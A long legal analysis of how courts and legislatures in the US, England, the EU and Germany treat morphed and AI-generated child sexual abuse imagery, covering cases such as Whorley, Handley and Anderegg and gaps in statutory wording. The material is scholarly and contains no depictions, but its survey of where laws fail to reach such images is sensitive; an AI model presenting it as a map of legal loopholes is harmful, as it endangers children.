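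The fact that no child took part in the scene did affect Mecham's sentence. The trial judge had sentenced him to 97 months after applying a federal sentencing rule for material that portrays sadistic or violent conduct. The rule raised the recommended range from 63–78 months to 97–121 months. Under Fifth Circuit precedent, an image is sadistic only if an objective observer would think it shows the victim in physical or emotional pain at the time the image was created. The distress Mecham's grandchildren felt afterwards did not count, and sexual conduct involving an obviously adult body was not enough to show physical pain.

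The court therefore sent the case back for resentencing, starting from the lower range. A morphed image can still qualify for the increase if the body is a young child's or reasonably appears to be, or if the conduct would be painful or cruel even for an adult. It is a little odd that emotional harm after the event was serious enough to put the images outside First Amendment protection but could not lengthen the sentence under this rule.

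### Images that nobody else sees or believes

The New Hampshire Supreme Court had already reached the opposite result on private possession in *State v. Zidel* (2008). The defendant possessed morphed images of several girls, whose parents identified them as under sixteen. He told the police that the pictures were only his "personal fantasy". The court held that convicting him violated the First Amendment, because an image that its owner keeps to himself does no demonstrable harm to a child. It ruled only on how the state had applied its law to Zidel, not on whether the statute was overbroad. Justice Hicks dissented, writing that a child "need not actually engage in the sexual activity depicted" to be a victim, as the Sun Journal (2008) reported.

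*Zidel* is a minority view. Courts in Alabama and Illinois have since joined the federal majority, with the Illinois Supreme Court doing so in 2022. Even in New Hampshire, the decision does not protect people who publish such images. The Concord Monitor's *Deepfake computer images can constitute harassment says NH Supreme Court* (2023) describes a later case in which a man posted fabricated images of his victim online.

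*Zidel* exposes a weakness in the reputational theory, though. Reputation depends on what other people think, so an image that nobody else sees cannot damage it. The usual answer is that any stored image may leak, which is realistic, since a technician found Mecham's files and someone handed Zidel's discs to the police. But this makes the harm depend on a later event, and in *Free Speech Coalition* the Supreme Court had objected to harms that were "contingent and indirect". Colloton's answer, that the child feels the damage directly, fits an image that someone sends to the child but not one that its maker keeps private.

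Emotional harm raises a similar problem if the child never learns of the image. In the Northern District of Ohio's *Doe et al v. Boland* (2011), both sides agreed that neither girl knew. Boland complained that the parents wanted money for harm "these children don't even know is going on" (Jones, 2012, *Poor Judgment Ends in Ohio Attorney Owing $300,000*). The Sixth Circuit upheld the award anyway.

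Boland had also told the people who saw the images that they were fabricated. A picture that everyone knows is fake does not damage a reputation the way defamation does. It can still humiliate a child if it circulates at school, and Colloton thought that the harm from online distribution did not depend on how realistic the image was. The two harms therefore cover convincing images that other people see and crude ones that the child finds out about, but not a crude image that its maker keeps private and the child never discovers.

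In *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation*, a student note in the *Alabama Law Review*, Jason (2025) proposes a theory that would cover altered images of real children. Jason argues that using a real child's image for sexual gratification is wrong because it violates the child's dignity. The argument is deontological, meaning that it judges an act by a moral rule and not by its consequences. The rule here is that nobody may treat another person solely as a means to an end. On this view, the act is wrong even if nobody else sees the image, the image is unconvincing and the child never hears of it.

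American law already forbids some acts that the victim never notices, as Jason points out. Touching an unconscious person can be battery, and doctors may not take a dead person's organs without that person's consent, even if there is no family to object. The authorities also tend to withhold autopsy photographs out of respect for the dead and their relatives. The theory explains why Boland could owe damages to girls who knew nothing about the images. It also addresses a problem with prosecuting private possession. The trial may be the first time strangers see the image and the child learns of it, which would be a reason not to prosecute if the only aim were to prevent distress.

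The analogies are not very close, however. Battery and organ donation involve physical interference with a body, and the autopsy rule concerns publishing photographs. None involves punishing someone for a picture they made and kept. *Stanley* is an obstacle to the theory, because objecting to how a person privately regards a child comes close to objecting to the person's thoughts. A defender of the theory could reply that an image, unlike a thought, uses the child's actual likeness. *Stevens* is another obstacle, since the Court said there that unprotected categories of speech must be historic and traditional. Jason acknowledges that courts have not settled on a single theory of the harm.

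### When the statute's wording decides the case

State prosecutions often fail before anyone reaches the First Amendment, because legislatures wrote many of the older statutes with cameras in mind. States have been catching up. Jason, relying on a survey from 2021, says that most states do not criminalise creating or distributing morphed images, but in April 2025 the sponsor of a Colorado bill counted thirty-seven states with laws on computer-generated or computer-edited CSAM. Small differences in wording have led courts to very different results:

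| Wording of the statute | Court | Does it cover a morphed image? |
|---|---|---|
| "visual reproduction" of a person under seventeen | Alabama appeals court, 2010 | Yes |
| "actual or simulated" sexual conduct by a child | Florida appeals court, 2011 | No; legislature later changed the law |
| "digitally reproduced visual material" that depicts a child | Colorado Supreme Court, 2025 | No; legislature had already changed the law |
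| "indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable child" | Maryland appeals court, 2025 | Yes |
| "performance" that includes sexual conduct by a child | New York appeals court, 2026 | No; legislature had already changed the law |

The Colorado case began in December 2023, when a school received an automated alert about a pupil's email account. Police concluded that the pupil, a fourteen-year-old known in court as S.G.H., had used a generative AI tool to make three classmates appear nude. Prosecutors brought six charges. In October 2025 the state's highest court ordered the trial court to dismiss all of them, in a ruling published by FindLaw as *People of the State of Colorado, In the Interest of Juvenile* (2025). The statute listed photographs, videos and several other formats, and then any "digitally reproduced" material. The court held that the images were not photographs, because no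 camera had recorded them, and not reproductions, because a reproduction is faithful to its source and S.G.H. had produced something new.

The court based its decision entirely on the statute's wording and expressly left the First Amendment argument undecided. Such gaps are hard to spot in advance. A few months before the decision, Jason had listed Colorado among the states whose laws covered any portrayal of a child in sexual conduct.

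Colorado's legislature had closed the gap earlier in 2025, too late for this case. The new definition covers "a realistic visual depiction" that someone has created, altered or produced by computer and that depicts an identifiable child "in whole or in part". The bill's sponsor was worried about composites of several real children in which no particular child can be recognised, but the definition may not cover them because it requires an identifiable child.

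The New York case, *People v. Lewis*, concerned whether Lewis had to register as a sex offender. Freeman (2026), in *The Federal Child-Pornography Crime of Which Defendant Was Convicted*, explains that he already had a federal conviction for sending his sixteen-year-old cousin sexual images that showed the cousin's face on adult bodies. He had to register in New York only if his conduct had also been a crime there, and the court held, over a long dissent, that it had not been. New York had prosecuted Paul Ferber under the same section decades earlier. According to AppealMate, a case-summary site, the court read that section as applying only to a performance by an actual child.

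New York had added performances "created or altered by digitization" to that section in July 2025. Courts often treat such an amendment as a sign that the old law did not cover the conduct, as the Colorado court did in S.G.H.'s case. However, Mealey's *Dissenting Justice* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge in New York did not think the amendment meant that morphed images had been lawful before. *Lewis* was also a decision about wording. It left the federal conviction in place and did not hold that New York lacked the power to ban the images.

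In *Douglas A. Brasse v. State of Maryland*, decided in March 2025, Maryland's intermediate appeals court resolved a constitutional challenge by interpreting the statute. Brasse, who had possessed recordings of real abuse, argued that the law was overbroad because it also banned computer-generated images of children who did not exist. Judge Graeff, writing for the court, held that the words "actual and identifiable child" limited the law to real children who could be identified. On that reading, the law covered morphed images and deepfakes of real children, which the court agreed were unprotected, but not images of invented children.

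These cases suggest that it is safer for a definition to describe what an image shows than how it was made, because words such as "reproduce" and "performance" tie a rule to the technology of the time. Alabama and Colorado courts drew opposite conclusions from forms of the same word. A definition should also state whether the image has to be realistic. Colorado now requires realism, and Maryland's test is whether an ordinary person would take the image to be of an actual child. The federal provision requires only that the child "appear" to be engaging in the conduct, and Jason found little or no case law on whether poor workmanship is a defence.

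The drafter also has to decide what "identifiable" means. Federal prosecutors need not prove who the child is, whereas Graeff read the Maryland law as referring to a child whose identity someone can establish. Neither approach fully deals with coincidence. Graeff acknowledged that a computer might create a face without reference to anyone that still looks just like a real child whom the state could bring to court. The Maryland statute might then ban an image that *Free Speech Coalition* protects. The court did not strike the law down for this reason, because it knew of no such prosecution and Brasse had offered no evidence that the problem was substantial. A chance resemblance is more likely with an image generator that produces new faces in very large numbers, and the operator may have no way of knowing about it.

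## Wholly invented children in US law

If the child in a picture does not exist, nobody's reputation or feelings are at stake, so the reasons courts gave for banning morphed images do not apply. The federal provision on photorealistic images is also of limited use, because defendants have a defence to most charges if they can prove that the images were made without using an actual child. Prosecutors therefore rely mainly on obscenity law, which does not require a victim. They have used it against comic books, emails and AI-generated images, and judges have usually let the charges stand. The main exception is *United States v. Anderegg*, in which a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that the government could not prosecute a man for keeping obscene images of invented children at home.

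### Drawings and emails

The leading case on drawings and text began in March 2004 at a public computer room for job seekers in Richmond, Virginia, where another visitor told staff what Dwight Whorley was viewing. Whorley was on probation after an earlier CSAM conviction. A jury convicted him on 74 counts, 60 of which did not involve a photograph. Those 60 covered twenty Japanese-style cartoons, each charged under two statutes, and twenty text-only emails, each charged under one of the two. The other fourteen counts concerned photographs of real children. The trial judge had dismissed a fifteenth because prosecutors had too little evidence that the person in the photograph was a minor, which they did not have to prove for the cartoons.

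In *US v. Dwight Whorley*, Niemeyer, Jones and Gregory (2008) disagreed about parts of the appeal, but the majority upheld every conviction. Whorley argued that the right to keep obscenity at home, recognised in *Stanley*, must include a right to receive it. Judge Niemeyer, writing for the majority, replied that the Supreme Court had rejected this argument many times. Section 1462, the general federal law on transporting obscene matter, punishes moving such material through commerce, including through an "interactive computer service". It applies only to people who knowingly receive the material, so an unwanted pop-up advertisement would not make anyone guilty. Niemeyer accepted that new technology might make it hard to say whether someone had "received" a file, but Whorley had repeatedly searched for this material.

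Whorley also argued that words alone cannot be obscene. The Supreme Court had already held otherwise in *Kaplan v. California* (1973), which involved a bookseller who sold a book of sexual descriptions with barely any plot. Section 1466A covers only visual depictions, but under *Whorley* a written story about an invented child can still violate section 1462 if it is obscene. Section 1462 may be worded broadly enough to cover a user who knowingly obtains such a story from an online chatbot.

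He challenged the cartoon counts, arguing that section 1466A must require a real child or else it would violate the First Amendment. Niemeyer rejected both parts of the argument, holding that the statute expressly does not require the minor to exist and that this branch of it is constitutional because it bans only obscene depictions.

The lack of a real child did not reduce Whorley's sentence either. He received 240 months in prison, and his criminal record raised the minimum for many of the counts to 180 months. When he argued that drawings were less serious than photographs, Niemeyer called the point "statutorily irrelevant" because Congress had chosen to punish both.

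Judge Gregory dissented in part. According to Stanford CIS (2009), an internet law centre at Stanford University, he asked whether the government could have convicted Vladimir Nabokov for emailing excerpts from *Lolita*. He also read section 1466A(a) as covering only actual children. Stanford CIS noted that the majority had upheld the email convictions without considering the literary or artistic merit of the text. Judge Jones shared "some disquiet" about these convictions but voted to uphold them because Whorley had never argued that his emails passed the *Miller* test. In the Fourth Circuit's 2009 order refusing a rehearing in *United States v. Whorley*, a dissenting judge thought the court should have examined the problem anyway because of its importance for free speech. The case therefore establishes that text can be obscene, but it gives little guidance on how to distinguish an obscene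 story from a serious novel on the same subject.

### The age of a drawn character

Christopher Handley's case raised the question of how to determine the age of a fictional character, which photographs of real children do not raise. Investigators found obscene manga, or Japanese comic books, in a package, and then more drawings at his home in Iowa. His lawyers argued that the law was too vague for anyone to follow, because fictional characters have no age and nobody can reliably tell a drawing of a sixteen-year-old from one of a nineteen-year-old.

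In *United States v. Handley*, Gritzner (2008) rejected the claim that the law is too vague. He reasoned that a "minor" is someone under eighteen, and that ordinary people understand what it means for a figure to appear to be one. Some drawings will be borderline, but Gritzner, relying on the Supreme Court's decision in *Williams*, held that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt addresses these cases. A jury that cannot decide whether a character is a minor should acquit. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives the jury no method for estimating the character's age.

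Handley succeeded in challenging section 1466A(a)(2) and (b)(2), which use only one part of the *Miller* test, the lack of serious value. The government called this material "per se obscenity" and argued that Congress had picked out depictions so extreme that they would always fail the full test, so a jury did not need to apply the other two parts. Gritzner held both provisions unconstitutional because a law can ban depictions made without actual minors only if they are obscene.

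The ruling had little effect on Handley's own case, since the same drawings also fell under the branch that requires obscenity. The U.S. Department of Justice (2008) told the Speaker of the House in a letter that it would not appeal because prosecutors could still proceed on every count, and because losing an appeal could create a precedent that bound other judges, which a district court's decision does not. The department also said it would continue to defend the branch that does not require obscenity. That branch remains in the statute. Its constitutional basis is weak, but a single trial judge's ruling has not eliminated it everywhere.

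Handley later pleaded guilty to possessing obscene drawings under section 1466A(b)(1), according to a U.S. Department of Justice press release. Before the plea, he argued that *Stanley* protected him. Gritzner rejected that argument because the drawings had moved in interstate commerce, which in his view took them outside the right to keep obscenity at home.

The Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa, has also upheld section 1466A where it requires obscenity. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), it rejected a facial challenge to the possession offence. It relied on *Buie* in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), an unpublished ruling about three anime images that officers had found on Seaton's computer. A jury had convicted him of receiving the images, and separately of possessing CSAM that showed real children.

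Seaton argued that section 1466A could not apply to him because the animated children were invented. The court replied that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether or not the children are real, and cited the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Arthur* (2022) to support its reading that the minor need not exist. It also held that a reasonable jury could find the images obscene and different from the books and films Seaton offered for comparison. As in *Whorley*, the obscenity charge under section 1466A was for receipt, so the court did not have to consider how *Stanley* applies to keeping such images at home.

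### United States v. Anderegg

The Anderegg case began in October 2023, when Meta reported an Instagram user to NCMEC for apparently sending AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government alleges that he made hundreds of photorealistic images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions.

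Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing, and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and with transferring them to someone under sixteen. The trial judge dismissed only the possession count, and the government appealed before trial. A unanimous Seventh Circuit panel upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026).

The government conceded that the charged images do not depict an actual child and that nobody can link them to one, so *Ferber* and *Osborne*, the Supreme Court decisions that allow bans on sexual depictions of real children, did not directly apply. Judge Lee asked whether *Stanley* would protect Anderegg if the images were ordinary obscenity, and then whether there was a reason to treat obscene images of invented children differently.

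As in Handley's case, the government's main argument against applying *Stanley* was about interstate commerce. It planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Lee was not persuaded, because the films in Robert Stanley's home had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The interstate commerce requirement mostly gives Congress the power to legislate and does not describe what is wrong with the conduct. Lee added that the Supreme Court decisions limiting *Stanley* had all involved importing, transporting or distributing obscene material. The government had also conceded at the hearing that the possession count relied solely on what Anderegg kept at home.

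The government also tried to limit *Stanley* to obscenity involving adults, relying on a sentence in *Williams* that said a government may not criminalise the mere possession of "obscene material involving adults". Lee thought the Supreme Court was only contrasting obscenity with CSAM in that sentence. *Stanley* itself depended on the privacy of the home, whatever the material showed.

That left the question of whether the government had a compelling reason to override *Stanley*, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. Its arguments were close to those the Supreme Court had rejected in *Free Speech Coalition*:

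- **Grooming.** Lee accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and that realistic virtual images may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games the Supreme Court had mentioned in 2002. But that Court had "flatly rejected" the argument.
- **Encouraging abuse.** The government said that AI-generated images could make sex with children seem normal. The Supreme Court had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. Lee compared the government's briefs from the two cases and found that it had restated its old arguments without providing more support for them.
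- **The market for real CSAM.** The government said that banning possession of virtual images would help to reduce this market, a claim the Supreme Court had found implausible.
- **Proof.** The government said that realistic AI-generated images make it harder to convict people who possess images of real children, and that investigators would waste time looking for children who do not exist. Lee considered this the same argument about indistinguishable images that had failed in 2002.

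In *Free Speech Coalition*, however, the Supreme Court rejected these arguments as reasons to ban speech that was not obscene. Anderegg's images are allegedly obscene, so the First Amendment would not protect him if he sold them. Lee treated a reason too weak to ban protected speech as also too weak to override the privacy of the home. This step has some support, because the Supreme Court has said that the right in *Stanley* does not depend on whether obscenity is protected, but it is probably the step in the opinion most open to challenge.

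### What the government can still charge

Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The production charge matters most for AI-generated images, because anyone who generates an image at home has produced it as well as possessed it. Producing obscene depictions carries the same penalties as distributing them. The government appealed only the possession ruling, so the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* also protects someone who makes obscene images at home and shows them to no one.

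The ruling's practical effect may therefore be smaller than it sounds. Almost everyone who possesses an image either made it or received it from someone else. Prosecutors can charge people with receipt for downloading obscene images, as they did with Whorley and Seaton, although they then have to prove how the defendant got the file. If Anderegg's production charge survives, the right to possess will help few people who generate images themselves.

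Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined but Judge Pryor, the third member of the panel, did not. In it, he asked the Supreme Court for guidance on virtual CSAM if an appropriate case arises. He recalled the warnings of Justices O'Connor and Thomas that technology might defeat enforcement, and wrote that, according to some experts, "that day may have arrived". He listed problems the government had not raised, but said the record was too thin to evaluate them.

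### Evidence on harm

The Seventh Circuit briefly considered research on whether these images lead to abuse and found it inconclusive. In a footnote, Lee cited a 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines. The report found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. An earlier report, from 2012, said that most research did not show that viewing CSAM causes people with no other risk factors to commit sex offences. It also cited findings that, among offenders at low risk of committing another sexual offence, frequency of pornography use did not appear to predict reoffending.

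The footnote also cites a 2009 psychology paper by Kevin Williams and colleagues, which explains why the connection is hard to interpret. Fantasies might encourage people to act, or people might fantasise about things they have already done. Or something else, such as a strong sex drive, might cause both.

The 43.9% figure does not distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only people who were caught, and the authorities may be more likely to search the computers of people they already suspect of abuse. All the research in the footnote is from before realistic image generators became widely available, so it is little evidence about wholly virtual images. It does not show that they are harmless, but it also does not establish the stronger connection that the Supreme Court asked for.

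The substitution argument, that synthetic images would drive out real ones, has similar problems because it assumes that viewers don't care whether an image is real. If some viewers want recordings of real abuse, synthetic images will not replace those recordings. But that preference would also weaken the government's claim that virtual images sustain demand for real ones.

The burden on investigators is easier to observe, and showing it does not require a theory of viewers' psychology. Lee's concurrence cites NCMEC, which says that even images with no real child strain police resources and make it harder to identify real victims. It also cites Enough Abuse, a campaign group, which warns that offenders may alter recordings of real children to make them look computer-generated. *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation*, a May 2026 memorandum from the North Dakota Legislature, also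 describes significant challenges in identifying victims.

It is less clear that banning possession would solve this problem. Police who find a realistic image would still have to consider whether a child is in danger, even if they could convict its owner whether or not the child is real. A ban would save them work only if it deterred people from making or keeping the images. It would make convictions easier when prosecutors cannot prove that a child is real, but in *Free Speech Coalition* the Supreme Court rejected that reason for banning lawful images.

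Lee's newest argument concerns training data. He cited a 2026 law review article by Benjamin Sobel, which reports that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. Lee suggested that if models are trained on recordings of real abuse, the market for AI-generated images might affect demand for those recordings. The reasoning in *Osborne* would then be relevant again, since the Supreme Court allowed a ban on possession in that case because it could reduce demand for new abuse. This argument was not available in 2002, because the Court was then considering images that did not come from models trained on huge collections of existing pictures.

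PACT, a child-protection group, says in its response, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, that AI-generated CSAM "is not created in a vacuum", because the technology depends on the images it has learned from.

Developers who collect billions of pictures from the web may include abuse images by accident, without paying for them or encouraging anyone to make them, so the presence of such images in a dataset does not by itself show that anyone wanted more of them. *Osborne* would be more relevant if prosecutors could show that people were seeking out recordings of abuse to train models. Even then, prosecutors might have to connect that demand to the model a defendant used, or to images like the ones he kept. The injury to the children in the dataset is a good reason for developers to remove the recordings, whether or not the argument about demand succeeds.

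### Whether the Supreme Court should change the rule

Some commentators think the Supreme Court should revisit its decisions because of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at this scale in 2002, and that their reasons should at least be reconsidered. PACT agrees, calling *Free Speech Coalition* a "dial-up-era" decision. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that *Anderegg* shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law on obscenity and CSAM. The exception in the title is presumably the one from *Stanley*, which decided *Anderegg*.

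Less than two weeks earlier, Calvert (2026) had defended free speech against this kind of pressure in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*. Calvert describes *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court's 2011 decision on violent video games, as a safeguard against weakening the First Amendment whenever a new technology appears. Barthold (2026) makes a similar general argument in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, written for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, that the alarm over AI is the latest in a long line of panics about new ways to communicate and does not justify distorting legal principles.

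Calvert's two positions may be consistent. Obscenity is already outside the First Amendment, so narrowing the right to keep it at home would not create a new category of unprotected speech. Overturning *Free Speech Coalition* would be a bigger change because it could allow the government to ban images that are not obscene and were made without a real child.

A free-speech advocate could still object to the smaller change. The Court in *Stanley* refused to let Georgia control a person's private thoughts, and that reasoning applies equally to viewing an AI-generated image and watching a film. Greater realism alone does not answer the objection. The government would need to show that possessing the images privately harms actual children, and for that it would have to rely on the inconclusive research and the argument about training data.

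### State possession laws

By August 2026, 46 states had criminalised AI-generated CSAM, according to Hayes's report for a Missouri television station, *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. That total does not show how many states ban images of wholly invented children, because some laws, such as Maryland's, apply only if the child is real and identifiable.

*Anderegg* directly binds only the federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. State courts do not have to follow it, even in those three states, but they do have to follow the Supreme Court decisions on which Lee relied. How vulnerable a state's possession law is therefore depends mostly on what it covers:

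| Material the law bans people from possessing | Position under the US Constitution |
|---|---|
| Real depictions | *Osborne* allows the ban, even at home |
| Morphed images of identifiable children | Most courts allow the ban, though New Hampshire's highest court did not allow it for private possession |
| Obscene images of invented children | *Anderegg* gives defendants an argument if they kept the images at home |
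| Images of invented children that are not obscene | *Free Speech Coalition* is a serious obstacle, wherever people keep the images |

Laws that ban non-obscene images of invented children were already vulnerable before *Anderegg*. The case creates a new risk for laws that legislatures had tried to make safe by requiring obscenity, but only when those laws are applied to possession at home. A state can still use them against someone who possesses obscene images elsewhere, and its separate bans on distributing such images do not depend on the outcome.

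Missouri's possession offence covers images of identifiable children and obscene material portraying a minor, so this argument could apply to part of it. In December 2025, a man in Columbia, Missouri, pleaded guilty to keeping AI-generated CSAM on his phone and received seven years in prison. Police had found more than 130 images, which he allegedly admitted making with an AI app. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) suggests that *Anderegg* could also lead to a constitutional test of Texas law.

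Jessica Seitz, who runs the Missouri Network Against Child Abuse, told Hayes that a Supreme Court decision upholding *Anderegg* could undo protections that states have already passed. She also expects investigators to spend more time proving where someone generated and stored an image. This could be difficult, since people carry their phones in and out of their homes, and images in an online account are stored on a company's computers. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide how *Stanley* applies in either situation, because the government had agreed that its possession charge covered only what Anderegg kept at home.

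## How other countries define the prohibited depiction

In *Anderegg*, the government conceded that nobody could link the images to an actual child, and it lost the possession charge. That concession would have made no difference in England. Most democracies protect free expression, but their courts usually let legislatures restrict it more than the First Amendment allows. Those legislatures have therefore been freer to ban images of invented children, though how much they prohibit varies widely.

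In England and Wales, the most serious offences depend on whether an image looks like a photograph. European Union law and German law depend partly on whether an image is realistic. Australia bans almost any sexual representation of a person who appears to be under eighteen. Canada's definition is nearly as broad, but its courts have made exceptions. Japan limits its main ban to depictions of real children.

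### Images that look like photographs

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered only photographs and films. In 1994 Parliament extended it to the "pseudo-photograph", meaning any image that "appears to be a photograph", regardless of who is in it or how it was made. An AI-generated picture of an invented child can therefore qualify as easily as a morphed image of a real one.

The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans making, distributing and showing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 bans possessing them, even at home, with a maximum of five years. A child is anyone under eighteen, though the limit was sixteen until 2004.

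The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, tells its lawyers in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* to ask whether an image would look like a photograph if printed. According to the guidance, people can alter real photographs to make them look AI-generated. In the United States, an offender might do this to support a claim that no real child was involved. In England this achieves little, because the offence and the maximum sentence are the same either way.

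A court also decides the subject's age by appearance. If a pseudo-photograph gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child. The same applies if the predominant impression is of a child but some physical features are those of an adult. Jurors decide this themselves, and the CPS notes that they are not allowed to hear expert evidence on age.

This rule does not apply to ordinary photographs, which must show somebody who really was under eighteen. The 1978 Act therefore doesn't cover an indecent photograph of a 25-year-old who looks fifteen, but it does cover an AI-generated image that looks identical. A caption saying that the AI-generated subject is 25 probably wouldn't exempt the image, since the Act refers only to the impression the image conveys.

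"Indecent" is also a lower threshold than obscenity. The jury applies an objective standard and takes the child's age into account, but the photographer's motive is irrelevant. Mai and colleagues explain that an erotic pose can make an image indecent, even without sexual activity.

*Goodland v DPP* (2000) limited the definition of a pseudo-photograph. The defendant had taped part of a photograph of a naked body onto a photograph of a girl of about ten. Magistrates in Bristol convicted him of making a pseudo-photograph, but the High Court disagreed, as the title of Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph* indicates. Two pieces of paper obviously taped together do not look like a photograph. The judges accepted that a photocopy of them might, because it could hide the join. Image-editing software routinely removes the join, so very few defendants could rely on this limit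 today.

Parliament closed another gap in 2008 by extending the definition of "photograph" to tracings and other images derived from all or part of a photograph. If someone uses software to turn an indecent photograph of a child into a cartoon, the cartoon counts as a photograph even though it doesn't look like one. It is less clear whether an AI model's output is "derived from" the photographs in its training data. The statute covers images derived from a combination of photographs, but its drafters were thinking of tracings, and a typical output does not correspond to any particular set of source pictures.

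The courts have also read the word "make" broadly. A person can make an image by opening an email attachment, downloading a file or watching a live stream, if they have the necessary knowledge. Someone who asks an online generator for an image and then displays it would struggle to argue that only the company made it.

### Drawings under English law

Drawings, cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs fall under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which bans possessing a "prohibited image" of a child. Prosecutors have to prove three things about the image:

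- it is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume that someone produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal;
- it focuses solely or principally on a child's genitals or anal region, or shows one of several listed sexual acts involving a child or taking place in a child's presence;
- it is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

The CPS treats the last requirement as a single test of obscenity in the ordinary dictionary sense, with "grossly offensive" and "disgusting" as examples. Unlike under the *Miller* test, a defendant cannot avoid conviction simply by showing that the work has serious artistic value. But the requirement that the image be pornographic gives artists some protection. If a picture belongs to a series, the court must consider that context, so a panel from a graphic novel may be lawful even if it would look pornographic alone.

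In England, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 expressly includes imaginary children. It treats a depicted person as a child if the image gives the impression that they are under eighteen. This avoids the argument Christopher Handley's lawyers made in Iowa, that cartoon characters have no age, but it doesn't make borderline drawings any easier to judge.

The offence covers only possession and carries a maximum sentence of three years. Making a drawing is not itself an offence under section 62, although the artist will normally then possess it. Distribution falls under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. *Obscene communication and publication*, a chapter from Oxford University Press, explains that making an obscene article is not itself an offence, but people who help to make one may be liable for its publication.

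Some critics think section 62 covers too much. Antoniou's *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013) reviewed the section's first three years and argued that Parliament, which was then considering a proposal to widen the offence, should narrow it instead. The case for narrowing it is strongest for crude drawings that nobody could mistake for a real child and that the maker shows to no one.

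Neither image offence covers written fiction. The 1959 Act covers it if someone publishes a text that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held in *R v GS* that sending obscene text to one person in an online chat could count as publication. That might matter to a chatbot operator, since each story goes to a single user. Possessing the story is lawful unless it contains advice on abusing children, because a separate law prohibits possessing "paedophile manuals".

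### Adults pretending to be children

Since 6 November 2026, England and Wales have had a third offence, section 67H of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008. It covers realistic pornography in which a reasonable person would think that at least one participant is, or is pretending to be, under sixteen. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is meant to cover adults role-playing as children, and that the people shown must appear to be real. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication.

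The reasonable person considers any sound or information that accompanies the image, so a title can make an otherwise lawful picture criminal. But an actor does not count as pretending to be under sixteen if it would be fanciful to think the actor really was.

The offence does not require obscenity. According to the *Guide to UK Pornography Laws 2026* by the solicitors JD Spicer Zeb, it covers realistic AI-generated people but probably not obvious drawings or animation. The offence adds little when an AI-generated subject already looks like a child, because the image will usually be a pseudo-photograph. It matters more when the subject could pass for an adult but the accompanying text gives her age as fifteen. If the text gives her age as seventeen, section 67H does not apply.

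### Realistic images in European Union law

An EU directive sets minimum standards that member states have to put into their own criminal law. Directive 2011/93 defines a child as anyone under eighteen and "child pornography" as four kinds of material:

1. material that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct;
2. depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes;
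3. the same kinds of material showing a person who *appears* to be a child;
4. "realistic images" of a child in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes.

The fourth category covers photorealistic invented children. The directive does not define "realistic", so national courts have to decide how closely a computer-generated figure or a detailed drawing must resemble a real child. Member states may ban plainly unrealistic cartoons or written fiction, but do not have to.

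The directive generally requires states to ban possession, with two relevant exceptions. Under Article 5(7), a state may permit material in the third category if the person was in fact an adult at the time. Under Article 5(8), it may permit someone to produce and possess realistic images solely for their own private use, provided that they used no material from the first three categories to make the images and there is no risk of dissemination.

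Article 5(8) resembles the right the Seventh Circuit recognised in *Anderegg*, but it is an option for legislatures and gives individuals no right. It also covers production, which *Anderegg* left undecided. Article 5(8) would be difficult to apply to AI-generated images. If a model's training data contained recordings of real abuse, a prosecutor could argue that the user had relied on prohibited material, even if the user did not know about it. A user of an online generator may also be unable to show that there is no risk of dissemination, because the company has handled the image and may have kept a copy.

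The EU has been revising the directive since 2024. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached agreement in June 2026, which Parliament announced in *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU agrees tougher child protection rules against AI-generated abuse* reports that the new text would expressly cover deepfake abuse material. The agreement was provisional and still needed both institutions' approval, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. In November, when the civil liberties committee was about to endorse the deal, the centre-right EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* described adoption as still to come. Member states will also need time to change their own laws, so the 2011 wording remains the practical reference for now.

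### Germany's different tests for different acts

Germany bans a wider range of material than the directive requires, but the type of depiction matters more for some offences than for others. Section 184b of its Criminal Code applies to pornographic "content" about a child under fourteen, including text, drawings and sound as well as photographs. The definition covers sexual acts and images of a partly or fully unclothed child in an unnaturally sexualised pose.

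| Act involving content about a child under fourteen | What the content has to be |
|---|---|
| Distributing it or making it public | Any such content, including drawings and written fiction |
| Possessing it or obtaining it for oneself | It reproduces an actual or realistic event |
| Producing it, with no plan to distribute it | It reproduces an actual event |

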